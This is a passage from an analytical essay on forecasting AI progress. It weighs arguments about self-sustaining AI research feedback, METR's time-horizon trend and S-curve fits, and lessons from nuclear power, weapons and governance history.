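The time needed to train and test a new model slows self-improvement, rather as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor. Burtsev calculates that an extra gain can multiply by at most $\mathcal{R}$ in each development cycle, however fast the research goes. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain needs nearly two years to double. A faster loop would need shorter cycles, perhaps through tool improvements that researchers can use the same week, without training a new model.

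He also shows that several companies can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published results and shared tools, together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. The same was true of Fermi's pile, where no single lump of uranium could have sustained the reaction.

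### Thorstad's case against a singularity

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the best-known philosophical argument against runaway self-improvement. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth in general intelligence, until it is far beyond human level and human history has changed fundamentally. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow.

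In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad begins by arguing that growth this unusual needs very strong evidence, and that showing it is physically possible does not meet the burden of proof.

His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, like fish in a pond after the easiest ones have been caught. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity has also fallen for computer chips. Thorstad argues that the problems themselves cause this decline, so it would continue even if AI replaced human researchers.

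Bottlenecks could also slow the process. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a procedure and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole procedure can never run more than ten times as fast. His fourth reason is physical constraints. Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors were already only about ten atoms across.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computation have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

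Later evidence has weakened this last reason the most. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had risen exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published the year after his paper, is a reasonable candidate. He could answer that Epoch's index rises in a straight line over the same period. But whether AI research sustains itself depends on how much improvements in algorithms increase research, not on the scale used to measure intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues note that rescaling ability changes both how much research each unit of ability produces and how many units better algorithms add, and the two changes cancel out.

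Thorstad's objections to philosophers' arguments for the hypothesis are more convincing. David Chalmers defended the claim that more intelligent systems are always proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped invent the computer. Thorstad answers that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement. Many people may also have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

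Bostrom models the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. His 18-month explosion requires difficulty to fall as intelligence rises, which he supports by supposing that computers kept doubling in ability while the effort devoted to them stayed about the same. Thorstad replies that the effort behind better chips had risen enormously, which suggests that difficulty was increasing.

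Other critics think Thorstad makes too much of diminishing returns. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed in 2023 that standard economic models produce hyperbolic growth even when ideas keep getting harder to find, provided that AI can do most human work and that economic output can pay for more AI. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post condensing Thorstad's paper, similarly argues that progress accelerates as long as the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. The last row of the table above is an example, because $\beta$ is positive there, which means ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth would slow by about a quarter with each doubling of efficiency. It speeds up only because the number of AI researchers doubles too. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise notes that each improvement can require more work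 than the last even while progress accelerates.

In reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, Thorstad said he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. They were one of his five reasons for doubting the hypothesis, and its defenders still needed strong evidence to overcome those reasons. He also said that his paper was about a technological singularity rather than an economic one, and that a permanently higher growth rate is not the same as a growth rate that keeps rising.

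He is right that models of explosive growth depend on assumptions that need evidence. But separating technology from economics doesn't help his argument much, because the same equation describes both. Diminishing returns alone cannot settle the question, so a sceptic has to argue that $r$ is below 1 or that AI will not be able to supply the research.

The two sides also disagree about how long the acceleration must last. Another commenter on *Summary* asked why growth must be sustained, since a few days of it might leave humans behind. A reply in the thread said that a short burst might resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a complete break in history. This is a fair defence of Thorstad's definition, but a short burst could still be dangerous.

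*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to overcome diminishing returns. In its model, advances in one field help research in others, and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it can't be used to predict when or whether that automation will happen.

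### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

Much of the public disagreement comes from different uses of the term "recursive self-improvement". Some people use it whenever AI helps to improve AI, others only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI does all the work (METR, 2026). The first has clearly happened. Cunningham and his co-authors study a stricter condition they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and computing power.

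To estimate whether AI has reached that point, they multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1. They put the first, the return to research, which corresponds to $r$, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. The second is how much AI ability rises when algorithms improve, which they estimate at 6.5 points on Epoch's index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third, how much each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, is the least certain. Given the other two, it would have to be at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

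Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude had made them about four times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also think the engineers probably overstated their gains, and helping engineers work faster does not speed up the computing-heavy parts of research by as much.

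Multiplying the three numbers gives a feedback of about 0.56, which is still large. As with a pile just below the threshold, feedback at that level multiplies growth in the long run by $1/(1 - 0.56)$, or about 2.3, as long as people and computing power keep increasing as before. METR's finding that Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before could therefore reflect strong feedback without a self-sustaining loop, or it could mostly reflect extra spending.

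The gap between 9% and 15% also makes the estimate look more secure than it is. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 2.5 to 10 times a year, and the paper's calculation uses 3. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, and AI would already be past the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would make the return to research lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. So the conclusion that the loop is still below the threshold is a reasonable best guess, but it could easily be wrong.

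Anthropic's own evidence also suggests that AI contributes a lot to research but does not yet set the pace of progress. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI, although the company says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research. These findings are compatible because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) explains, a larger role for AI in research does not show that each round of improvement increases the capacity for the next one. Naam argues that AI manages only fairly short research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, which also suggests that the self-improvement loop is weaker than benchmark scores imply.

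Several obstacles could keep the feedback loop weak. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and one estimate is that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Many algorithmic improvements also work best in very large training runs. If companies could not keep increasing the size of those runs, AI researchers might find better algorithms that nobody had enough chips to benefit from. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the blog Interconnects, argues that adding more agents to a problem produces more and more repetition and waste, and predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

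AI may also speed up only the parts of research where it is easy to check whether a change worked. Suppose that training a model involves two equally costly processes and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling until something improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A company going through one could temporarily meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion, because his reproduction number drops as opportunities within one approach to AI run out, although a major scientific advance could raise it again.

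The two METR researchers find the evidence for each of these obstacles too weak to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data from AI companies would narrow the range. Outsiders have almost no information on how much of its research budget each company spends on running AI researchers, or on how much switching to a better model speeds up a whole project rather than a single coding task.

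## Nuclear power, expert forecasts and political control

Nine years before Fermi started his pile, the leading nuclear physicist dismissed atomic power. By 1970, planners expected the United States to have nearly three times as much nuclear power in 1980 as utilities actually built. People can therefore cite nuclear history as a reason to distrust either doubters or enthusiasts, depending on the episode they choose. That history also includes trends that governments deliberately ended, which the records for buildings and aircraft do not.

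### Physicists who doubted the chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in September 1933 about splitting atoms with proton beams. According to The Times, he said that anyone who hoped to get power this way was "talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, argues that he was right about the method he was discussing. Protons and nuclei repel each other because both carry a positive charge, so few protons hit a nucleus and the beam uses far more energy than it releases. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with Rutherford, and that he limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge, a qualification that retellings usually leave out.

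Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Nazi Germany, read the report in London and kept thinking about it. While waiting to cross a road, he realised that neutrons might sustain a chain reaction, because they have no charge and so nuclei do not repel them. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord dates this to the morning after Rutherford's remark, but the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October, some weeks later.

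The historian John Jenkin suspects that Rutherford knew about the possibility and played it down to delay a terrible weapon. If so, his remark was not a sincere forecast. Ord replies that the public would still have been wrong to trust it.

Szilard correctly described how a nuclear chain reaction would work, but he knew of no element that could sustain one. He spent years looking, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. Within days, chemists in Berlin submitted the paper reporting that uranium splits, and Szilard reinstated the patent when he heard. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that someone can sometimes know before everyone else that a technology is possible. That is true, but Szilard could not predict when the technology would arrive.

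Early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about Szilard's idea of a uranium chain reaction. Fermi said "Nuts!", then explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* asks what physical argument Fermi could have had and suggests that the idea may simply have felt crazy to him. But by Szilard's own account, Fermi had already thought of it independently and had discussed it at a meeting in Washington.

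Nobody knew how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Fermi later recalled that a slightly higher or lower probability could have determined whether a chain reaction was possible. Yudkowsky conceded in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* that the 10% estimate may have been justifiable, because every route to the bomb seems to have depended on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. For the first measurement, Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and in March 1939 he and a colleague detected the neutrons in an afternoon.

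### The fire alarm essay and its sample of failures

These stories became well known in AI debates through Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm helps because it lets people react without looking foolish. He argues that the signs of approaching AGI will always be open to dispute, as the smoke was, so people who wait for an alarm will wait too long.

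Yudkowsky cites as evidence Fermi's estimate and Wilbur Wright's remark in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Wright and his brother flew in 1903. Yudkowsky argues that a technology feels distant to anyone who does not yet see how to build it, whether it is fifty years away or two. He also thinks experts judge how hard future work will be by the tools they have now, as Rutherford may have done when physicists had to split atoms laboriously with particle beams.

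This explanation is more useful than the anecdotes, because AI researchers could make the same mistake. The anecdotes are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, points out that the only evidence for Wright's prediction is his own 1908 speech, given when he had reason to make his success sound surprising. It also argues that a 10% forecast is not a clear failure when the event happens, since one in ten such forecasts should come true. A commenter replies that an expert who says "remote" and means 10% still misleads people. This is a good reason to ask AI experts for numerical probabilities.

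The reply's main objection is that these cases are a selected sample, like a list of technologies picked because they stalled. If experts had made 10,000 confident statements that some technology was impossible or far off, and 99% were right, a writer could still easily find four good examples among the 100 failures. Another commenter argues that even a selected sample can be informative if the pool is small. If the bomb and the aeroplane are among the hundred most important inventions, at least 2% of such inventions surprised nearly everyone. That is a reasonable lower bound, but it is also compatible with experts usually being right.

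Yudkowsky's essay describes a better test. He asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. One said that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take some common sense to interpret. Language models passed 80% in 2019, so the prediction seems to have held, but only narrowly. A single prediction is weak evidence, but many collected this way would give a fair record, because nobody could select them after seeing the outcomes.

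### Forecasts of nuclear electricity

The experts who planned nuclear power stations made the opposite mistake. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed twelve years of forecasts for American nuclear capacity in 1980. The IAEA promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts (one gigawatt, or GW, is roughly the output of one large reactor).

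| Year of forecast | Capacity expected in 1980 | Compared with actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 GW | 0.8 times |
| 1964 | 75 GW | 1.4 times |
| 1967 | 145 GW | 2.8 times |
| 1971 | 151 GW | 2.9 times |
| 1972 | 132 GW | 2.5 times |
| 1974 | 102 GW | 2.0 times |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate, and the one made nine years later, with more information, was much worse. The IAEA suggested that forecasters had raised their estimates because designs kept improving and the early stations worked well. Both were true, but neither meant that utilities would need as many reactors as forecast.

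French planners made a similar mistake even though they expected growth to slow. Electricity use in France rose by about 7% a year in the 1960s. In 1973 a government commission forecast use of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, which implied growth of a little under 6% a year from 1970. According to figures from Global Chance, a French energy association, use grew by only 3.8% a year and reached 430 terawatt-hours in 2000. The difference of two percentage points, compounded over thirty years, made the forecast 74% too high.

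World nuclear capacity grew from less than 20 GW in 1970 to about 320 GW in 1990. It had reached only 377 GW by the end of 2024, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*, not counting about 20 GW of reactors in suspended operation. Some forecasts made after growth stalled were too low. According to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, the International Energy Agency expected in 2000 that capacity would be 323 GW in 2020, which was more than a tenth too low. By 2025 the IAEA had raised its projections five years in a row, to between 561 and about 990 GW in 2050. World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* lists demand from technology companies among the reasons.

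### Why reactor building slowed

American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, but less than half as fast after the 1973 oil crisis. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compared models from the early 1970s and found that they drastically overestimated American energy use in 2000. The models did not account for the later jumps in oil prices or the efficiency gains that followed. Only one forecast came close, and it was meant to show a possible future with renewable energy rather than to predict the likely one. The IAEA (1989) attributed cancelled and delayed reactors to slower growth in electricity use.

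Reactors also cost far more than utilities expected. The US Congressional Budget Office later calculated that reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the original estimates. Regulators changed safety rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Delays were expensive because interest built up on the debt before the reactor earned any revenue. At 10% interest, a debt grows by 61% in five years.

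Accidents probably contributed less to nuclear power's early decline than people often assume. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That accident and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened opposition and led to stricter rules. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last ones in 2023.

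France kept building nuclear plants even though demand grew much more slowly than planned. Its state-owned utility cancelled no orders, and according to Global Chance the country ended up with more nuclear capacity than it needed. Slow demand therefore did not stop construction where a government was willing to build anyway. AI developers can correct a bad forecast sooner than utilities could, because they plan data centres a few years ahead rather than a decade. But they can make the utilities' mistake of treating technical success as proof of future demand.

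### Bigger bombs, then fewer bombs

The largest nuclear bombs stopped getting more powerful mainly because nobody had a use for more power. The record had doubled about every 17 months, from about 21 kilotons in 1945 to 50 megatons in October 1961, when the Soviet Union tested Tsar Bomba. Another 65 years at that rate would have produced a bomb that released as much energy as the Sun gives off in five hours. Nobody has tested a larger bomb since Tsar Bomba, although its designers had planned it for 100 megatons.

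Large bombs waste much of their energy. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings rises with the cube root of the yield $Y$, so the area destroyed rises as

$$Y^{2/3}$$

A 50-megaton bomb therefore destroys about 14 times the area that a one-megaton bomb does, while fifty one-megaton bombs could destroy 50 times the area. Tsar Bomba also weighed about 27 tonnes, too heavy for any practical missile. As missiles became more accurate, military planners chose smaller warheads and put several on each missile. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests came two years after the peak. It made a larger test harder to carry out, but it did not cause the military's shift in preference to smaller warheads.

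The number of warheads peaked much later, at about 70,000 in 1986, and has since fallen to about 12,000. Treaties contributed more to this decline, but they were not the only cause. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and had fallen by roughly a quarter by the early 1980s because the United States retired older short-range and air-defence weapons, which no treaty required it to do. The world total kept rising because the Soviet Union was still building warheads. It fell as the Cold War ended and agreements in 1987 and 1991 let each side check the other's cuts.

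Governments also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. His warning may have helped to prevent that outcome, since a forecast of this kind can fail because people believe it and act on it.

### What a pause does to a trend

Some AI developers paused training runs in 2026 over safety concerns, and in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace. The US government has refused to slow down. The history of bomb yields offers little guidance here, because yields stopped growing once more power was no longer useful, whereas AI developers would have to hold back from something they still want. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, including that its advantages do not level off.

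According to Fermi, in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, he, Szilard and other physicists agreed privately in 1939 to delay publishing their findings. Then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard still wanted the others to stay silent, since Joliot would fall behind if he alone shared his results. Fermi thought secrecy no longer made sense, and their department at Columbia University decided to publish, partly because of a mistaken belief that the results had already leaked to a physicist in Illinois. Szilard had told him the results himself, and the physicist had promised to keep them secret.

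The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but design work continued. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months exploded Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear test in history. If AI developers stop training large models but continue their research, they too could make an unusually large advance when they resume.

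A short pause also has little effect on an exponential trend. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a complete two-week halt leaves it about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been, and a one-year halt leaves it one-eighth as long. In both cases, the halt delays the trend, but growth continues at the same rate once work resumes. A forecaster who sees a flat stretch in AI progress therefore needs to know whether developers were unable to improve their models or had decided to wait.

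The 1963 test ban lasted partly because other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away. It exempted underground tests, which were harder to detect, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. An AI agreement that covered only public releases might similarly let companies keep training more capable models for internal use.

### What AI researchers borrow from nuclear governance

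Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She sorted them into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a powerful technology. One study in this group notes that Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets despite intense security, and warns AI companies not to postpone safety work in the belief that they can keep a secret lead. Others examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so proposals that lock in one country's lead in AI may also fail.

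Researchers in international security apply ideas about arms races and deterrence to AI. The best-known example is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an adaptation of mutual assured destruction in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. In another study's model of a technology race, spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

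The third area is international institutions, where many researchers propose an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. Critics reply that the agency has struggled to enforce its own rules, that inspectors cannot count software as they count nuclear material, and that no event like Hiroshima has united governments about the danger of AI. In the fourth area, domestic regulation, researchers borrow from reactor licensing. They propose requiring developers to show that risks are below a set threshold, report incidents and carry insurance. Hatz finds this work fairly optimistic. But stricter licensing also helped to make reactors slow and expensive to build, so advocates of similar rules for AI should say whether they would accept slower and more expensive development.

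Hatz acknowledges that there has been only one nuclear age, so researchers cannot see what would have happened under other policies. AI may also change so quickly that a different part of nuclear history becomes the most relevant before researchers can publish. She argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts and warnings about approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

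That is a good defence of using nuclear history to design policies. It does not help much with predicting AI progress, since a policy idea can be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Hatz also excluded works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations, so her sample probably includes too few people who see no lessons in it.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Software is easy to copy. Klyman and Piliero note that once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. The best reply is that copying makes misuse harder to prevent but does not produce a better model, so a government that wanted to slow progress would need to control only the developers training the most advanced models.

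AI also has many uses. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but a model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help someone make a nerve agent. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that existing regulators should deal with AI sector by sector. Governments could instead limit the largest training runs, whatever the models are for. They would then give up benefits as well as avoid dangers, as Germany and Italy did when they closed their reactors.

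Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Private development makes secret government control harder, but it does not have to prevent regulation. Private utilities owned most American reactors and still needed licences. Klyman and Piliero also point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

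*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects to picturing AI risk as a sudden catastrophe. It compares AI to a nuclear winter, whose effects would spread through food and climate systems in complex ways, and warns against all-or-nothing thinking. Disinformation and political polarisation fit this pattern of complex, spreading effects fairly well. But a nuclear winter would begin with a nuclear war, so the comparison gives no reason to ignore sudden dangers.

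Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no scarce ingredient equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, because one company in Taiwan makes most of them with machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have taken many chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about controlling chips, and some of the researchers Hatz reviewed think inspectors could verify an AI treaty by tracking chips. Hatz notes that chips would be harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

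Nuclear controls were imperfect too. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lacked the industry to enrich it. Several countries built that industry despite the restrictions, but it took them years. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay competitors, but they treat this as a limitation because the controls cannot permanently stop AI from spreading. A delay of several years could be enough for someone who only wants AI progress to slow down.

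## Telling exponential growth from an S-curve

Nuclear capacity, bomb yields and warhead numbers all stopped rising, and AI's growth trends will stop too, because anything that keeps doubling eventually needs more chips, electricity or money than the world has. The slogan that every exponential becomes an S-curve is roughly true, although some growth ends in a fall rather than a plateau, as it did for warheads. But the slogan is equally consistent with a trend that bends next month and one that bends after twenty more doublings, when the quantity will be about a million times larger. To date the bend, a forecaster has to see it in the data or know the ceiling from another source. Seeing it in the data is much harder than textbook drawings of S-curves suggest.

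### Why the bend shows so late

A quantity $N$ that follows a logistic curve with ceiling $K$ has the value

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

at time $t$, where $r$ is the growth rate at the start and $t_0$ is the date of the inflection point, when $N$ is half of $K$. Long before $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve almost coincides with the pure exponential

$$E(t) = K e^{r(t-t_0)}$$

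Writing the logistic in terms of this exponential gives $N = KE/(K+E)$. It follows that $N/E = K/(K+E)$ and $N/K = E/(K+E)$. These two fractions add up to 1, so

$$\frac{E-N}{E} = \frac{N}{K}$$

The left side is the shortfall, the fraction by which the S-curve has dropped below the exponential. The right side is the fraction of the ceiling that growth has reached. An S-curve at one twentieth of its ceiling is therefore only 5% below the exponential, and at the inflection point it is 50% below.

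The same formula gives the time between those two points. At one twentieth of the ceiling, $e^{r(t_0-t)}$ equals 19, so the inflection point comes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ original doubling times later. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, that is about 17 months.

| Share of the ceiling reached (and shortfall) | Time left until the inflection point | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
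| 5% | 17 months | 4.2 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| 50% | none | 8 months |

The S-curve falls a factor of two below the exponential only in the last row, so a single measurement that could be wrong by a factor of two cannot reveal the bend any earlier. Measuring many models helps because some of the errors cancel out. The growth rate also gives an earlier warning than the level, as it did for world population, but the forecaster has to estimate the original rate from the same noisy points. If that rate also rises, as it seems to have done in METR's data in 2024, the rise can hide the first half of a bend.

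The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose the best model's true horizon is 16 hours. Extrapolating the exponential trend from earlier models would give 32 hours for this model if the ceiling is 32 hours, 16.8 if it is 320 hours, and 16.1 if it is a working year of 2,000 hours. Data with a twofold error cannot separate these cases, even though growth is already halfway to a 32-hour ceiling, while the inflection point for a 2,000-hour ceiling is still 28 months away. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its horizons, since small differences in data from only the left side of the curve produce very different ceilings.

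### The Wharton paper

A team from the Wharton business school fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed. Their paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, first appeared in February 2026 and was later accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They presented the result as contradicting METR, which they took to be claiming that such fits put the inflection point far in the future. METR does say on its website that a logistic curve fits poorly, because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but it gives no date for an inflection point.

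The result depends heavily on how the team measured the fit. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same at one minute as at four hours. The Wharton team fitted its sigmoid by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, so a four-hour miss counts 57,600 times as much as a one-minute miss, and the few most recent models almost entirely determine the curve. METR's horizon estimates are also least precise for those models. The team acknowledged that the different methods made its comparison with METR's fit unfair, that it had tested every curve on the same data used to fit it, and that its own curves had more adjustable parameters than METR's.

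The paper's second model divides AI ability into two parts. Base ability comes from more training data, larger models and simple instruction tuning, while reasoning ability comes from the later training stages that produced the reasoning models. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the model multiplies them together. If both parts double every eight months, for example, their product doubles every four. Once one part levels off, the product doubles only every eight months, and once both have, growth stops. The paper extends this argument mathematically to any number of abilities that level off one after another, with overall growth slowing each time.

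This plausibly explains how a curve could look healthy while the factors driving it were running out, but the plateau follows from allowing only two factors. A third, such as a new training method, would postpone it. Unlike Stine's curve for transport, which assumed that a successor would always arrive, this model assumes that none will. The paper concedes that many other factors matter and that there is too little public information to model them separately.

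The team said it wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own. That goal is reasonable, and the logistic formula supports it. The title and the claim about the inflection point go beyond that goal, because they describe what had already happened by early 2026.

### What the next models showed

Scott Alexander put the paper first in his list of plateaus predicted too early. His post on Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by the X user Tenobrus, which adds the first model released after the analysis to a plot of the paper's fitted curve. Alexander concludes that exponentials do flatten, but that this "doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis".

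One more doubling of the time horizon would be enough to contradict the paper's first curve, because a logistic past its inflection point is already above half its ceiling and can never double again. At the end of 2025, the longest horizon METR had published was about 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the fitted curve passed near that point, its ceiling was below about ten hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, with a horizon that now stands at 11 hours 59 minutes, and in May it added Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

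The first of those results is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on a few tasks. In a March analysis of how modelling choices affect its results, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only tasks it has never made public. The figure fell by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would fit under a ten-hour ceiling. Most of the difference came from four public tasks in machine-learning research. Opus 4.5's success rates on them ranged from 0 to 50%, and Opus 4.6's from 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the model is just good at this kind of task. Mythos is harder to reconcile with the curve, although its result lies at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure.

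Alexander's criticism does not apply to the two-part model, which stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. Results from AI models released that spring therefore could not be used to tell the two curves apart. Evidence from the second half of the year mostly counts against a plateau. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found some abilities still growing exponentially. METR's study of Anthropic found that progress there had sped up, by a factor of 1.3 to 3 according to Infobae. Neither finding is a direct test, because neither extends the data series the team fitted its curves to.

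The Wharton team does not appear to have answered Alexander publicly. In the abstract of the conference version, the team still places the inflection point in the past and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. One useful way would be to require anyone who publishes a curve to state which result, by which date, would show that the curve was wrong.

METR's original exponential would not have passed such a test either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. In a January note on the limits of the measure, one of that paper's main authors wrote that the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030 (METR, 2026). Counting back from the start of 2030, with a doubling every seven months, gives about two hours for the spring of 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon was six times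 that. Growth had sped up, so the trend underestimated the horizon, whereas sceptics had expected it to overestimate.

### Several curves through the same points

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the Wharton paper's better point more carefully. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It then fits four curves to ability over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. All four curves fit the data about equally well but lead to very different dates.

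| Growth of the time horizon | Reaches one working month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off at a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the analysis had left out older models. He guessed that an exponential or something slightly faster would fit best if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. The post's author added the older models and found that the curves still fit about equally well, partly because the trend has a kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve follows well. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like von Foerster's for population, but the data did not constrain that date.

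People who expect growth faster than exponential also have an argument that does not depend on fitting a curve to the data. An AI system that could do any intellectual task would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually steepen if AI gets that far. METR called this a good argument in its January note but warned that there is very little data on how sharply the curve would steepen. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the setting that controls the steepening can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

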